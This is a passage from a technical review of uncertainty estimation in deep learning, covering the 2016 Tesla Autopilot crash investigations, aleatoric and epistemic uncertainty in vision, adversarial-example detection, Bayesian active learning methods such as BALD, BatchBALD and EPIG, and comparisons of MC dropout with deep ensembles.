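McAllister and colleagues admitted that separate modules are easier to validate, but proposed that every component should use Bayesian deep learning because engineers could then train the whole pipeline together, combine the uncertainties and maintain more uniform code. They also claimed that uncertainties from other techniques, such as ensembles, cannot necessarily be combined in a meaningful way, but offered no derivation or experiment to support this. Engineers can pass an ensemble's predictions to the next layer just as they would a set of dropout samples. Gal himself treated ensemble members as posterior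 samples a year later, in work on adversarial images.

The paper reports no test of a complete pipeline. Passing on many samples was too slow for real-time driving, and McAllister and colleagues left open how to represent epistemic uncertainty efficiently and how approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer.

### The trailer crash

The motivating accident happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, when a Tesla Model S hit a semitrailer turning left across its path. The car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps it in its lane and controls its speed. Its driver died. McAllister and colleagues wrote that a perception component had confused the trailer's white side with bright sky and that the error had spread to motion planning. Kendall and Gal gave the same account in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). They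 also described an image classifier that had labelled two African Americans as gorillas, and concluded that real-time Bayesian deep learning could have averted both errors.

Both papers cite the investigation by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report that closed it, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), does not mention the trailer's colour or the sky. NHTSA found that Tesla had designed its automatic braking for rear-end collisions. The camera's classifier relied on many images of the rears of vehicles, so the side of a trailer was not a valid target for it. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. None of the companies NHTSA surveyed had designed their braking systems to respond to crossing traffic up to the 2016 model year, and NHTSA found no defect.

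A month after the position paper appeared, a second federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness reported no problem with glare. Investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but none related to the crash. The pale trailer may still have blended into the sky in the camera's view, but neither investigation produced evidence that it did.

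An uncertainty estimate alone would not have made the car brake. The side of a trailer was unfamiliar to a classifier built on the rears of vehicles, so a good estimate might well have been high. But the car braked automatically only if camera and radar agreed, and its designers had tried to avoid braking for harmless objects. With cruise control on, the system could already brake for an object it could not classify if both sensors detected it, but the car's data contain no sign that it detected anything. The designers would have had to let the camera's uncertainty override the radar, which would have caused more false braking at 74 miles per hour.

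A warning to the driver looks more promising. According to NHTSA, the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. The car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used Autopilot, but each time the first chime sounded, he touched the wheel before the second. An early alarm might have made him look up. It is doubtful that the camera could have triggered one in time, because in an earlier government-sponsored test of crossing traffic, the system usually recognised the target very late or not at all.

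The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation as the probable cause, and it criticised a design that let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. Tesla's manual limited automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software did not enforce this. Enforcing the limit would have prevented automatic steering on the road where the crash happened, without any estimate of uncertainty. On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 collided with another tractor-trailer at an intersection in Delray Beach, Florida, and one person died, according to the NTSB's brief (2020).

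### Which uncertainty matters in computer vision

Kendall and Gal measured how much each kind of uncertainty contributes when a network labels every pixel of an image or estimates each pixel's distance, but they did not test their claim about the accidents. The 2016 dropout work used the same noise, 1/τ, for every input. Kendall and Gal had the network predict the noise for each pixel, so a featureless wall could have a larger value than a sharply textured one.

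For pixel i, the network outputs a prediction ŷ_i and a number s_i, the logarithm of the noise variance. With D pixels, training minimises

(1/D) Σ_i [ ½ exp(−s_i) (y_i − ŷ_i)² + ½ s_i ]

The first term of the loss shrinks the penalty for an error when the predicted noise is large. The second term increases with the predicted noise, which stops the network from predicting high noise for every pixel. For an error of 2, a noise variance of 1 gives a loss of 2, a variance of 4 gives 1.19 and a variance of 100 gives 2.32. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict the noise without noise labels. The experiments used a version based on absolute errors, which worked better.

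Kendall and Gal added epistemic uncertainty by using MC dropout with 50 passes, and they replaced 1/τ in the total variance with the average of the 50 predicted noise variances. For classification, they added random noise of a learned size to the scores before the softmax and averaged the results.

The gains in accuracy were small. On the CamVid road scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 67.1% for the plain network, 67.4% with aleatoric uncertainty, 67.2% with epistemic uncertainty and 67.5% with both. On indoor scenes from NYUv2, the figures were 36.5%, 37.1%, 36.7% and 37.3%, in the same order. For distance estimates on the Make3D images, modelling aleatoric uncertainty cut the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149. Adding epistemic uncertainty left that figure unchanged and raised the root-mean-square error from 3.93 to 4.08.

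Kendall and Gal concluded that large data sets remove most epistemic uncertainty, so aleatoric uncertainty is more useful to model there. One of their data sets, CamVid, is large only in its number of labelled pixels. It has 367 training images with about 170,000 labelled pixels each, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Kendall and Gal also trained models on parts of each data set and tested them on unrelated images.

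| Task | Training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Distance | Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Distance | All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Distance | All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling | Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Labelling | Half of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
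| Labelling | All of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Labelling | All of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Epistemic uncertainty fell as the training data grew and rose on unfamiliar images, as the safety argument requires. Kendall and Gal stated that aleatoric uncertainty does not rise on unfamiliar images. This held when the model estimated distance, but aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled when it labelled images. The distance model trained on a quarter of Make3D had higher epistemic uncertainty on Make3D than the fully trained model had on indoor rooms (7.73 against 4.87), so an alarm threshold set for one model would not suit another. The tests replaced streets with living rooms, which is a far larger change than an unusual view of a trailer.

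Kendall and Gal recommended epistemic uncertainty for safety-critical uses, but it was also the slower kind to compute. One pass took 150 milliseconds on a graphics processor of the time, and 50 passes often took 50 times as long, or 7.5 seconds. The Tesla would have covered about 250 metres in that time. Kendall and Gal left real-time epistemic uncertainty to future research.

### Adversarial images

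An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it with high confidence. Such inputs severely test whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data, because the attacker searches for cases where the network is confidently wrong. One hypothesis is that adversarial images lie off the "manifold" of natural images, the thin region of all possible pixel patterns that real pictures occupy. If so, they should be detectable by their high epistemic uncertainty.

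Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that mutual information is better suited to detecting adversarial examples than predictive entropy, which is also high for harmless, ambiguous images. They took 3,000 random pairs of handwritten digits from different classes and blended each pair halfway in two ways. Blending the pixels gave unnatural images, while blending inside a network that compresses and reconstructs digits gave plausible but ambiguous ones. Entropy did not distinguish the two kinds of image, but mutual information was clearly higher for the unnatural ones.

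Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, which limits its use as a defence. Many attacks raise the probability of a wrong class, and an attack that brings the averaged prediction close to certainty also brings the mutual information close to zero.

Smith and Gal then tested detection of attacked images on photographs of cats and dogs. They retrained only the last layer of a large image network, using dropout in that layer and 20 passes at test time. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked images from normal and noisy ones at the smaller of two attack strengths.

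| Attack | Entropy, no dropout | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout | Attack success, no dropout | Attack success, dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic iterative | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 76% | 90% |
| Fast gradient | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 52% | 56% |
| Momentum iterative | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 74% | 92% |

Only mutual information did better than chance. An entropy score of 0.05 means the network was nearly always more confident about attacked images than about ordinary ones. Mutual information was a weak detector, and on fast-gradient attacks that succeeded it fell to 0.50. In Smith and Gal's results, attacks at both strengths changed the label more often with dropout on, although they wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack. Dropout also lowered this network's accuracy, which they thought might be because they had retrained only the last part.

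Smith and Gal found a cause for some of the failures by mapping the network's uncertainty over a two-dimensional space of generated digits. The map had "holes", regions where the generated images were nonsense but the network classified them confidently, for example labelling one a 2. They suggested that dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one solution, and that attacks exploit the holes this leaves. A small ensemble of dropout networks, trained from different starting points, removed some of the holes. They did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence.

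Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that an idealised model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. Its output must stay the same under every transformation that leaves the true class unchanged, and it must give low-confidence predictions far from all valid inputs. The proof assumes the model is continuous, so its output cannot change much within a small enough distance of a training point. Invariance to the transformations extends this protection to all valid inputs, and inputs far from them receive low-confidence predictions. For example, if the data lie on two concentric spheres, one for each class, a rotation-invariant model needs only one training point from each.

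The result assumes two classes, no training input that carries both labels, a perfect fit to the training data and perfect epistemic uncertainty. The condition on transformations is the hardest to meet, because nobody can list every way to change a photograph of a cat so that it still shows a cat. A model that met this condition would already classify every valid image correctly, so the theorem describes an ideal defence and gives no guarantee for any trained image classifier.

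Gal and Smith tested the idea with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on synthetic digit images whose true density they knew. The near-exact uncertainty correlated with that density, and the adversarial images lay off the image manifold. They also built a new attack on dropout models, which searches for regions where the uncertainty is wrongly low and needs no access to the network's gradients, and they proposed a defence against it.

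Later tests did not confirm that mutual information is generally the best detector. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) found that predictive entropy was clearly better than mutual information at separating 1,000 attacked recordings from 1,000 clean ones. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), epistemic measures did worse than total and aleatoric measures against the fast gradient attack, but best against a stronger, iterative attack. A defender who does not know which attack to expect therefore cannot tell which measure to use.

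## Choosing which data to label, 2017–2026

Active learning lets researchers test uncertainty estimates by counting labels, whereas the case for uncertainty in self-driving cars rested on accidents that nobody could rerun. Researchers first train a model on a few labelled examples. An acquisition function then scores every example in a large unlabelled pool, a person labels the highest-scoring ones, and researchers retrain the model on the enlarged set. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out. If epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data could reduce, choosing examples by it should reach a given accuracy with fewer labels than choosing at random.

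### Ignoring noise

Predictive entropy and mutual information, which serves here under the name BALD score, rank noisy inputs differently. Suppose four sampled networks give these probabilities that an animal is a cat and not a dog:

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Predictive entropy | BALD score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal lying down | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
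| Same animal, next video frame | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Animal seen from behind | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| Blurred animal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |

Predictive entropy ranks all four images as equally worth labelling, but the BALD score is zero for the blurred animal, whose label would teach the model nothing.

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, tried both scores on the MNIST digits, using MC dropout to sample the networks. They began with 20 labelled digits and added ten at a time, up to 1,000. They also tried the variation ratio, which is one minus the probability of the likeliest class. These are the numbers of labels each method needed, averaged over three runs:

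| Test error | BALD | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 145 | 120 | 165 | 255 |
| 5% | 335 | 295 | 355 | 835 |

On MNIST, BALD needed 60% fewer labels than random selection to reach 5% error, but it was only slightly better than predictive entropy, and the variation ratio was better than both. Most MNIST digits are easy to read, which probably left little noise for BALD to avoid.

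Gal and colleagues also found that their dropout networks reached higher accuracy than ordinary networks that gave a single answer per image. The networks differed in how they made final predictions as well as how they chose images to label, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from using uncertainty to choose images.

Their medical test used 900 photographs of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on a large general image collection, adding 100 lesions per round. BALD reached a higher AUROC sooner than random choice on both test splits, and it selected more of the malignant cases. After four rounds it did better than a model trained on the whole pool. They suggested that BALD might have avoided images with noisy labels, but did not check this. The test sets held only 200 images each, and results differed widely between the two.

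*Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) tested the noise argument more directly. It used generated pictures of characters, some of them covered by random shapes so that even a perfect model would remain unsure. Selection by predictive entropy favoured the covered characters, and the model learned poorly from them, as earlier work on the same kind of data had found. BALD did not have this problem.

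### Near-duplicates in a batch

Retraining a network after every label takes too long and would keep specialists waiting between scans, so researchers collect labels in batches. The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the highest-scoring examples. In the table of animals, a batch of two would consist of the animal lying down and the next frame of the same video, whose scores add up to 2 bits. But the first label settles which pair of networks is right, so the second adds nothing and the batch provides only 1 bit. The animal lying down and the animal seen from behind together provide 1.92 bits, because the second label separates the networks that remain after the first.

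Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum of separate scores with the mutual information between the weights and all the labels in the batch at once:

BatchBALD(x_1, …, x_b) = H(y_1, …, y_b) − E_w[ H(y_1 | w) + … + H(y_b | w) ]

The second term is a simple sum because the labels are independent of one another once the weights w are fixed. The first term, the joint entropy of the labels, takes a lot of computation because a batch of ten examples with ten classes has ten billion possible label combinations. Kirsch and colleagues computed it exactly for roughly the first four examples and estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations after that.

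Trying every possible batch would also take too much computation, so they built each batch greedily, adding whichever example raised the joint score most. The score has diminishing returns, meaning an example never adds more to a batch than to a smaller batch contained in it. A known theorem guarantees that, for such scores, the greedy batch reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

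They first tested it on a version of MNIST with three slightly noisy copies of every digit. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD performed well. On ordinary MNIST, the median run reached 95% accuracy with 200 labels under BatchBALD and 250 under BALD. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, BatchBALD beat random choice, but BALD did not, even with batches of five. The gain was smaller on CINIC-10, a set of colour photographs. BatchBALD needed 1,170 labels to reach 59% accuracy there, and BALD needed 1,330.

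### Sampling by score

While computing plain BALD scores, Kirsch and colleagues had noticed that a little extra noise in the scores usually improved the results. Their 2021 work turned this into a method. It draws the batch at random, with the probability of drawing example i proportional to a power of its score:

p(i) ∝ s_i^β

The parameter β sets how strongly an image's score affects its chance of being picked for labelling. With β = 1, an image scoring 0.8 is four times as likely to be picked first as an image scoring 0.2. Setting β to 0 makes the choice random, and a very large β selects the top-scoring batch. The reason for adding randomness is that scores are calculated with the current model and become more out of date with each new label. On MNIST, after about 50 further labels, the images that had started in the top 1% tended to rank below the others, because the model had by then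 learned from similar ones. Rankings stayed useful for longer later in training. A model with 20 labels could follow its ranking for about 20 more without loss, and a model with 120 labels could do so for 50.

Kirsch and colleagues measured how long each method took to choose a batch from 10,000 images in ten classes. BADGE, a method from another group, uses clustering to keep a batch varied.

| Batch size | Top-scoring | Sampling by score | BADGE | BatchBALD |
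| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 9.2 s | 566 s |
| 100 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 82 s | 5,364 s |
| 500 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 409 s | 29,984 s |

BatchBALD took over eight hours to choose 500 images, so in practice it suits batches of about five to ten. On MNIST with repeated digits, sampling by score nearly matched BatchBALD with β = 1 and did better with β = 8. Users in the field could rarely find the best β, because tuning it uses the labels the method is meant to save, so Kirsch and colleagues generally recommend β = 1. On 500,000 traffic-camera images with duplicates and unbalanced classes, and with batches of 100, sampling by BALD score performed as well as BADGE. Both did slightly better than top-scoring BALD and much better than random choice. In *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) instead looked for an approximation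 to the joint score that takes less computation.

### Information about the weights or about the predictions

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch, Gal and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that BALD measures information about a model's weights, although most users care only about its predictions. Many weights in a large network make no difference on the inputs it will meet, and BALD does not account for which inputs those are. It can therefore favour examples that do little to improve those predictions, and choosing better batches does not fix this.

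Their extreme case is a Gaussian process used to predict only at inputs between 0 and 1. If M is large, observations at M, 2M and so on up to M² lie far from one another and from that region. Each one still gives half a bit of information about the function as a whole, so the BALD score of the set grows without limit as M increases, while the information about the function between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

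This also happens with ordinary pools. Bickford Smith and colleagues ran active learning 100 times with a Gaussian process on a two-dimensional, two-class problem. BALD kept choosing points at the edges of the input space. Larger pools contained more of these points and led to lower accuracy. With 100,000 candidates, BALD did far worse than random choice. The experiment did not use dropout, so dropout's crude posterior cannot be the cause.

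Their replacement is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It needs a distribution p* of target inputs, the ones on which the model will have to make predictions. For a candidate x it computes

EPIG(x) = E[ H(y* | x*) − H(y* | x*, x, y) ]

where the average runs over target inputs x* drawn from p* and over the labels y that the model considers possible for x. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the target's label y* now, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain after learning y.

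Suppose the cat and dog classifier will be used with a camera that films animals only from behind, and that the four networks split on those pictures exactly as they do on the third image in the table. Labelling the picture of the animal lying down would leave either networks 1 and 2 or networks 3 and 4. Either pair would be as divided about animals seen from behind as all four were, so the picture's EPIG is zero, although its BALD score is a full bit. The picture taken from behind has a lower BALD score but an EPIG of 0.86 bits.

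Computing EPIG does not require retraining the model for every possible label. The same sampled networks give the joint probability of the pair (y, y*), and EPIG measures how far this differs from the product of the two separate probabilities. For classification, EPIG takes as much computation as BALD multiplied by the number of target inputs. The idea goes back to MacKay in 1992, as noted in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), which introduced the name EPIG.

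On three small public data sets, with either a random forest or a dropout network, EPIG matched or beat BALD. The more telling tests used three versions of MNIST, each with a budget of 300 labels and 20 runs. The first version had a balanced pool. In the second, half the digit classes were ten times rarer than the rest. The third required only telling 1s from 7s, though the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG beat both BALD and random choice on every version, and its lead over BALD was largest on the third, where four-fifths of the pool was irrelevant. EPIG still performed well when Bickford Smith and colleagues withheld the true target distribution and drew the target inputs from the pool.

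*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG ignores what a label would teach about a model's hyperparameters, the settings that govern the whole model, such as the smoothness of a Gaussian process. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to pretrained models for tabular data, keeping their weights frozen. The method adds a candidate to the examples in the model's input, once with each possible label, and measures how much the predictions for the targets change, so it needs no posterior over the weights.

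### Learning from the unlabelled pool

The networks in these experiments mostly trained on only the labelled examples, although the pool held thousands of unlabelled ones. This weakness was already visible in 2017. With 1,000 labels, the best active-learning method had an error of 1.64% on MNIST, while a ladder network that also learned from 59,000 unlabelled digits reached 0.84%, even though its labelled examples were chosen at random.

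Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, argued that leaving unlabelled data out of training harms the choice of which data to label as well as the predictions. A model can learn from unlabelled images which inputs resemble one another. Without that training, it uses labels to resolve uncertainty that the unlabelled images could have removed.

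They also found that the noise estimates BALD uses were unreliable. They trained networks on 10 MNIST digits and then on 10,000. With MC dropout, deep ensembles and a standard variational method, much of the small-data model's estimated noise disappeared at 10,000 digits, so it was really epistemic uncertainty. Because BALD subtracts the estimated noise, these errors change which images it ranks highest.

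As a remedy, they train a large encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into internal features, on the unlabelled pool and then freeze it. Only a small prediction head learns from labels and has uncertain weights. BALD and EPIG both assume that the model will update on a new label exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and a small head comes closer to doing so than a whole network. It is also faster, cutting one round of EPIG on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from 42 minutes to 29 seconds.

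The new models predicted much better than the old ones, but BALD still did not reliably improve on random choice. On MNIST, it clearly beat random choice with only two of four combinations of encoder and head, while EPIG's advantage was more consistent across all four. On ImageNet photographs sorted into eleven broad classes, EPIG beat random choice, BALD and six other methods, including three that choose examples to cover the range of inputs and had done well in earlier work.

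### Preference labels for language models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a preference model learns to predict such choices. Each comparison takes a person's time, and people agree on only about 60–75% of them. In 2022, Gleave and Irving used BALD with an ensemble of fully fine-tuned language models to choose which comparisons to label, and found that it did no better than choosing at random.

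In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, a 2024 OATML paper, Melo, Tigas and colleagues reproduced that failure and traced it largely to redundancy. Their pool, drawn from 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, contained only about 14,000 distinct prompts. The preference model's uncertainty about a prompt is likely to extend to several pairs of answers to it, and BALD scores them all highly. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct. Joint scoring, as in BatchBALD, would have required too much computation for batches of the size they needed.

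Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score:

score = BALD(prompt, answer 1, answer 2) + β · entropy of the chosen prompts

The frozen language model turns each prompt into a vector, and the entropy term favours prompts whose vectors lie in sparsely covered regions. The program updates this term after each choice within a batch, which takes little compute. For the BALD term, the researchers trained an ensemble of small networks on top of the frozen language model, because fine-tuning several copies of a model with billions of weights would have taken too much compute.

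BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, which differed from the training data. It also beat three versions of sampling by score. With language models of 70 and 140 billion weights in place of 7 billion, the saving on Reddit stayed between 31% and 33%, and BALD still showed no benefit there. On the news summaries, plain BALD improved on random choice but fell behind BAL-PM as the number of labels grew.

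The entropy term uses no preference labels and no posterior over the weights, so part of the reduction in labels comes from spreading them over more prompts. Melo and colleagues removed each term in turn and report that both matter. They also warn that the entropy term could reward nonsensical prompts if the language model gives them widely scattered vectors. They measured how well the preference model predicted people's choices and left to future work whether a language model trained with it gives better answers.

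### Comparisons with random choice

Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth also reviewed tests by other groups up to early 2024. Three studies that combined BALD with learning from unlabelled data found clear gains on text. Four found that BALD was sometimes better and sometimes worse than random choice on image classification. Another four tried several selection methods on several image data sets and found that none reliably beat random choice once the model had learned from the unlabelled images.

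Bickford Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results. Many of these studies used BALD, which has the faults described above. They also used carefully prepared benchmark pools, in which almost every image is relevant and the classes are balanced, so a random sample is already a good one. The group's own results fit the second explanation, since the gains from both BALD and EPIG were especially large when the pool included many irrelevant classes. A group choosing among clean images can therefore expect little from active learning, while a group with data scraped from the web may save a good deal of labelling. The evidence for EPIG is weaker than its results suggest, because its proposers ran the main tests and no earlier study had tried it with models that learn from unlabelled data.

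Label savings are also weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are good. Like the AUROC, top-scoring selection depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so it does not test calibration. A warning system in a car or a clinic needs a threshold, so the size of the score matters there. Adding noise to the BALD scores even improved selection, although it made the estimates worse. BALD did worse than random choice on the two-dimensional problem because it selected for the wrong information, and a more accurate posterior would not have changed that. On MNIST, MC dropout classed much of the model's epistemic uncertainty as noise, yet selection by EPIG scores computed from dropout samples still beat random choice on the same digits.

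## Dropout against ensembles and near-exact inference, 2017–2026

MC dropout samples thinned copies of a single network. Training several networks separately and comparing their answers is a more direct way to learn whether networks agree about an input. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, at DeepMind, proposed this as a non-Bayesian alternative in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which appeared at a conference in 2017. Their comparison with dropout grew into a dispute about whether researchers should try to approximate the posterior at all.

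### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, the user trains several networks, typically five, and averages their predicted probabilities. Each network trains on the whole data set, but starts from different random weights and processes the examples in a different order. This is enough to make the networks differ, because training can end at many separate solutions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried the bootstrap, which trains each network on a resampled copy of the data containing only about 63% of the distinct examples, and found that it made the results worse.

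In regression, each network predicts a noise variance as well as a mean. The ensemble's variance is the average of the predicted noise variances plus the variance of the means. Kendall and Gal computed the same sum from dropout passes.

On the ten regression sets from the 2016 dropout paper, ensembles of five networks had clearly better log-likelihoods than dropout on some sets and about the same on others. On Yacht Hydrodynamics, the ensemble had a better log-likelihood (−1.18 against −1.55) but a larger average error (1.58 against 1.11). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several networks, because the ensemble learned a separate noise level for each input, while dropout in the 2016 results assumed the same noise everywhere.

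Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. As the ensemble grew, its predictive entropy on the letters rose much faster than dropout's did with the same number of passes. Dropout still confidently classified some letters as digits, with entropy near zero. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. As with any sampling method, an ensemble's uncertainty estimate does not reveal a mistake that all its networks make.

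On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not run dropout there because of the computation required.

### Rankings under graded corruption

Most of these tests used either data similar to the training set or unrelated data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested the range in between. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. The correct labels were still known, so they could measure whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

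They compared the plain network, MC dropout with 128 passes, and an ensemble of ten networks. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant chosen on held-out data, and a variational method that gives each weight an independent normal distribution. Another version of dropout needed less computation because it dropped units only before the last layer. The table gives the median across the corrupted sets and, for calibration error, the upper quartile, which reflects the harder corruptions. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the true label. Lower is better in every column.

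| Method | CIFAR-10: Brier, median | Calibration error, median | Calibration error, upper quartile | ImageNet: Brier, median | Calibration error, median | Calibration error, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
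| Variational | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run | not run |
| MC dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption increased, but ensembles degraded least. On CIFAR-10, dropout matched them at the median, though its calibration error was well above theirs on the harder corruptions. On ImageNet, dropout had a lower calibration error than the plain network but a worse Brier score, so its confidence matched its accuracy better on average while its predictions were worse overall. Temperature scaling worked on ordinary test images but lost much of its benefit under heavy corruption, because its constant was fitted to uncorrupted data.

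The variational method's ranking depended on the data. On MNIST digits, it was the least accurate method on ordinary test images and by far the best on strongly rotated or shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger problems. On 37 million records of advertising clicks, it performed poorly at every level of corruption. Dropout's best result came from the advertising data, where it had a better Brier score than the ensemble once random values had replaced more than 60% of the categorical entries.

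Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles' lead came from having more weights than a single network. They doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, but the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and heavy corruption. They also found that five networks gave most of the benefit of a much larger ensemble.

Even the best method, the ensemble, was unreliable. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. When the ensemble was at least 90% confident, it was right less than 65% of the time.

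### Certainty between two clusters

These benchmarks rank methods by their results but do not show whether dropout fails because the Bayesian model is poor or because dropout approximates it badly. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, separated the two explanations for a simple case. When the training data form two clusters, a good model should be less certain in the gap between them. Foong and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot be less certain in the gap under MC dropout, whatever the dropout rate, weights or prior, provided dropout is not applied to the inputs.

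The proof is short. The network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units plus a constant b. Hidden unit i outputs max(0, a_i(x)), where a_i(x) is a linear function of the input. Dropout varies the output weights w_i independently, so the variance of the output is

V[f(x)] = Σ_i V[w_i] · max(0, a_i(x))² + V[b]

The square of max(0, a linear function) is a convex curve, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. A sum of such curves is also convex, so the variance in the gap can never exceed the larger of the variances at its two ends. In a network with b fixed and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose output weights each have variance 0.1, the output variance is 0.1x². With data at −1 and 1, the variance is 0.1 at both points and zero halfway between them, so the network is most certain where it has no data.

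Foong and colleagues proved a slightly weaker limit for the mean-field approximation, the variational method with independent normal weights. On certain lines in input space, including those through the origin, the variance between two points cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the points. Both proofs depend on the output weights being independent. Correlated weights add negative terms to the variance, which allow it to peak between the points.

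The exact posterior does not have this defect. Foong and colleagues ran HMC on the same model and computed the Gaussian process that the network becomes at infinite width. The two agreed closely, and both were much less certain in the gap than near the data. An earlier paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), found that the standard regression benchmarks do not test for this defect, so dropout could do well on them in 2016 despite having it.

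Foong and colleagues proved that the limit disappears in principle with two or more hidden layers, because some mean-field or dropout distribution over the weights can then come arbitrarily close to any desired mean and variance. But training did not find these distributions, and in deeper networks both methods were still often about ten times too confident between the clusters. When Foong and colleagues started training from a distribution with the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the variational objective is at least partly at fault.

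They then ran active learning on 11,934 measurements of a naval propulsion system. They started with five labelled points and added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the error after the last round. Always predicting the average would score about 1. The Gaussian process stands in for exact inference.

| Hidden layers | Gaussian process: active | Random | Mean-field: active | Random | MC dropout: active | Random |
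| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing points by exact uncertainty cut the error to about a third. Choosing them by approximate uncertainty did much worse than random choice with one hidden layer, and made little difference with four. The mean-field network never picked points from the clusters nearest the centre of the data. Dropout kept returning to clusters it had already sampled heavily because its uncertainty there did not fall, which recalls Osband's objection to a fixed dropout rate. The experiment covers one data set with 14 inputs, and dropout did help on image data, so the result shows how these methods can fail but is weak evidence of how often they do.

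### The Oxford reply: depth in place of correlations

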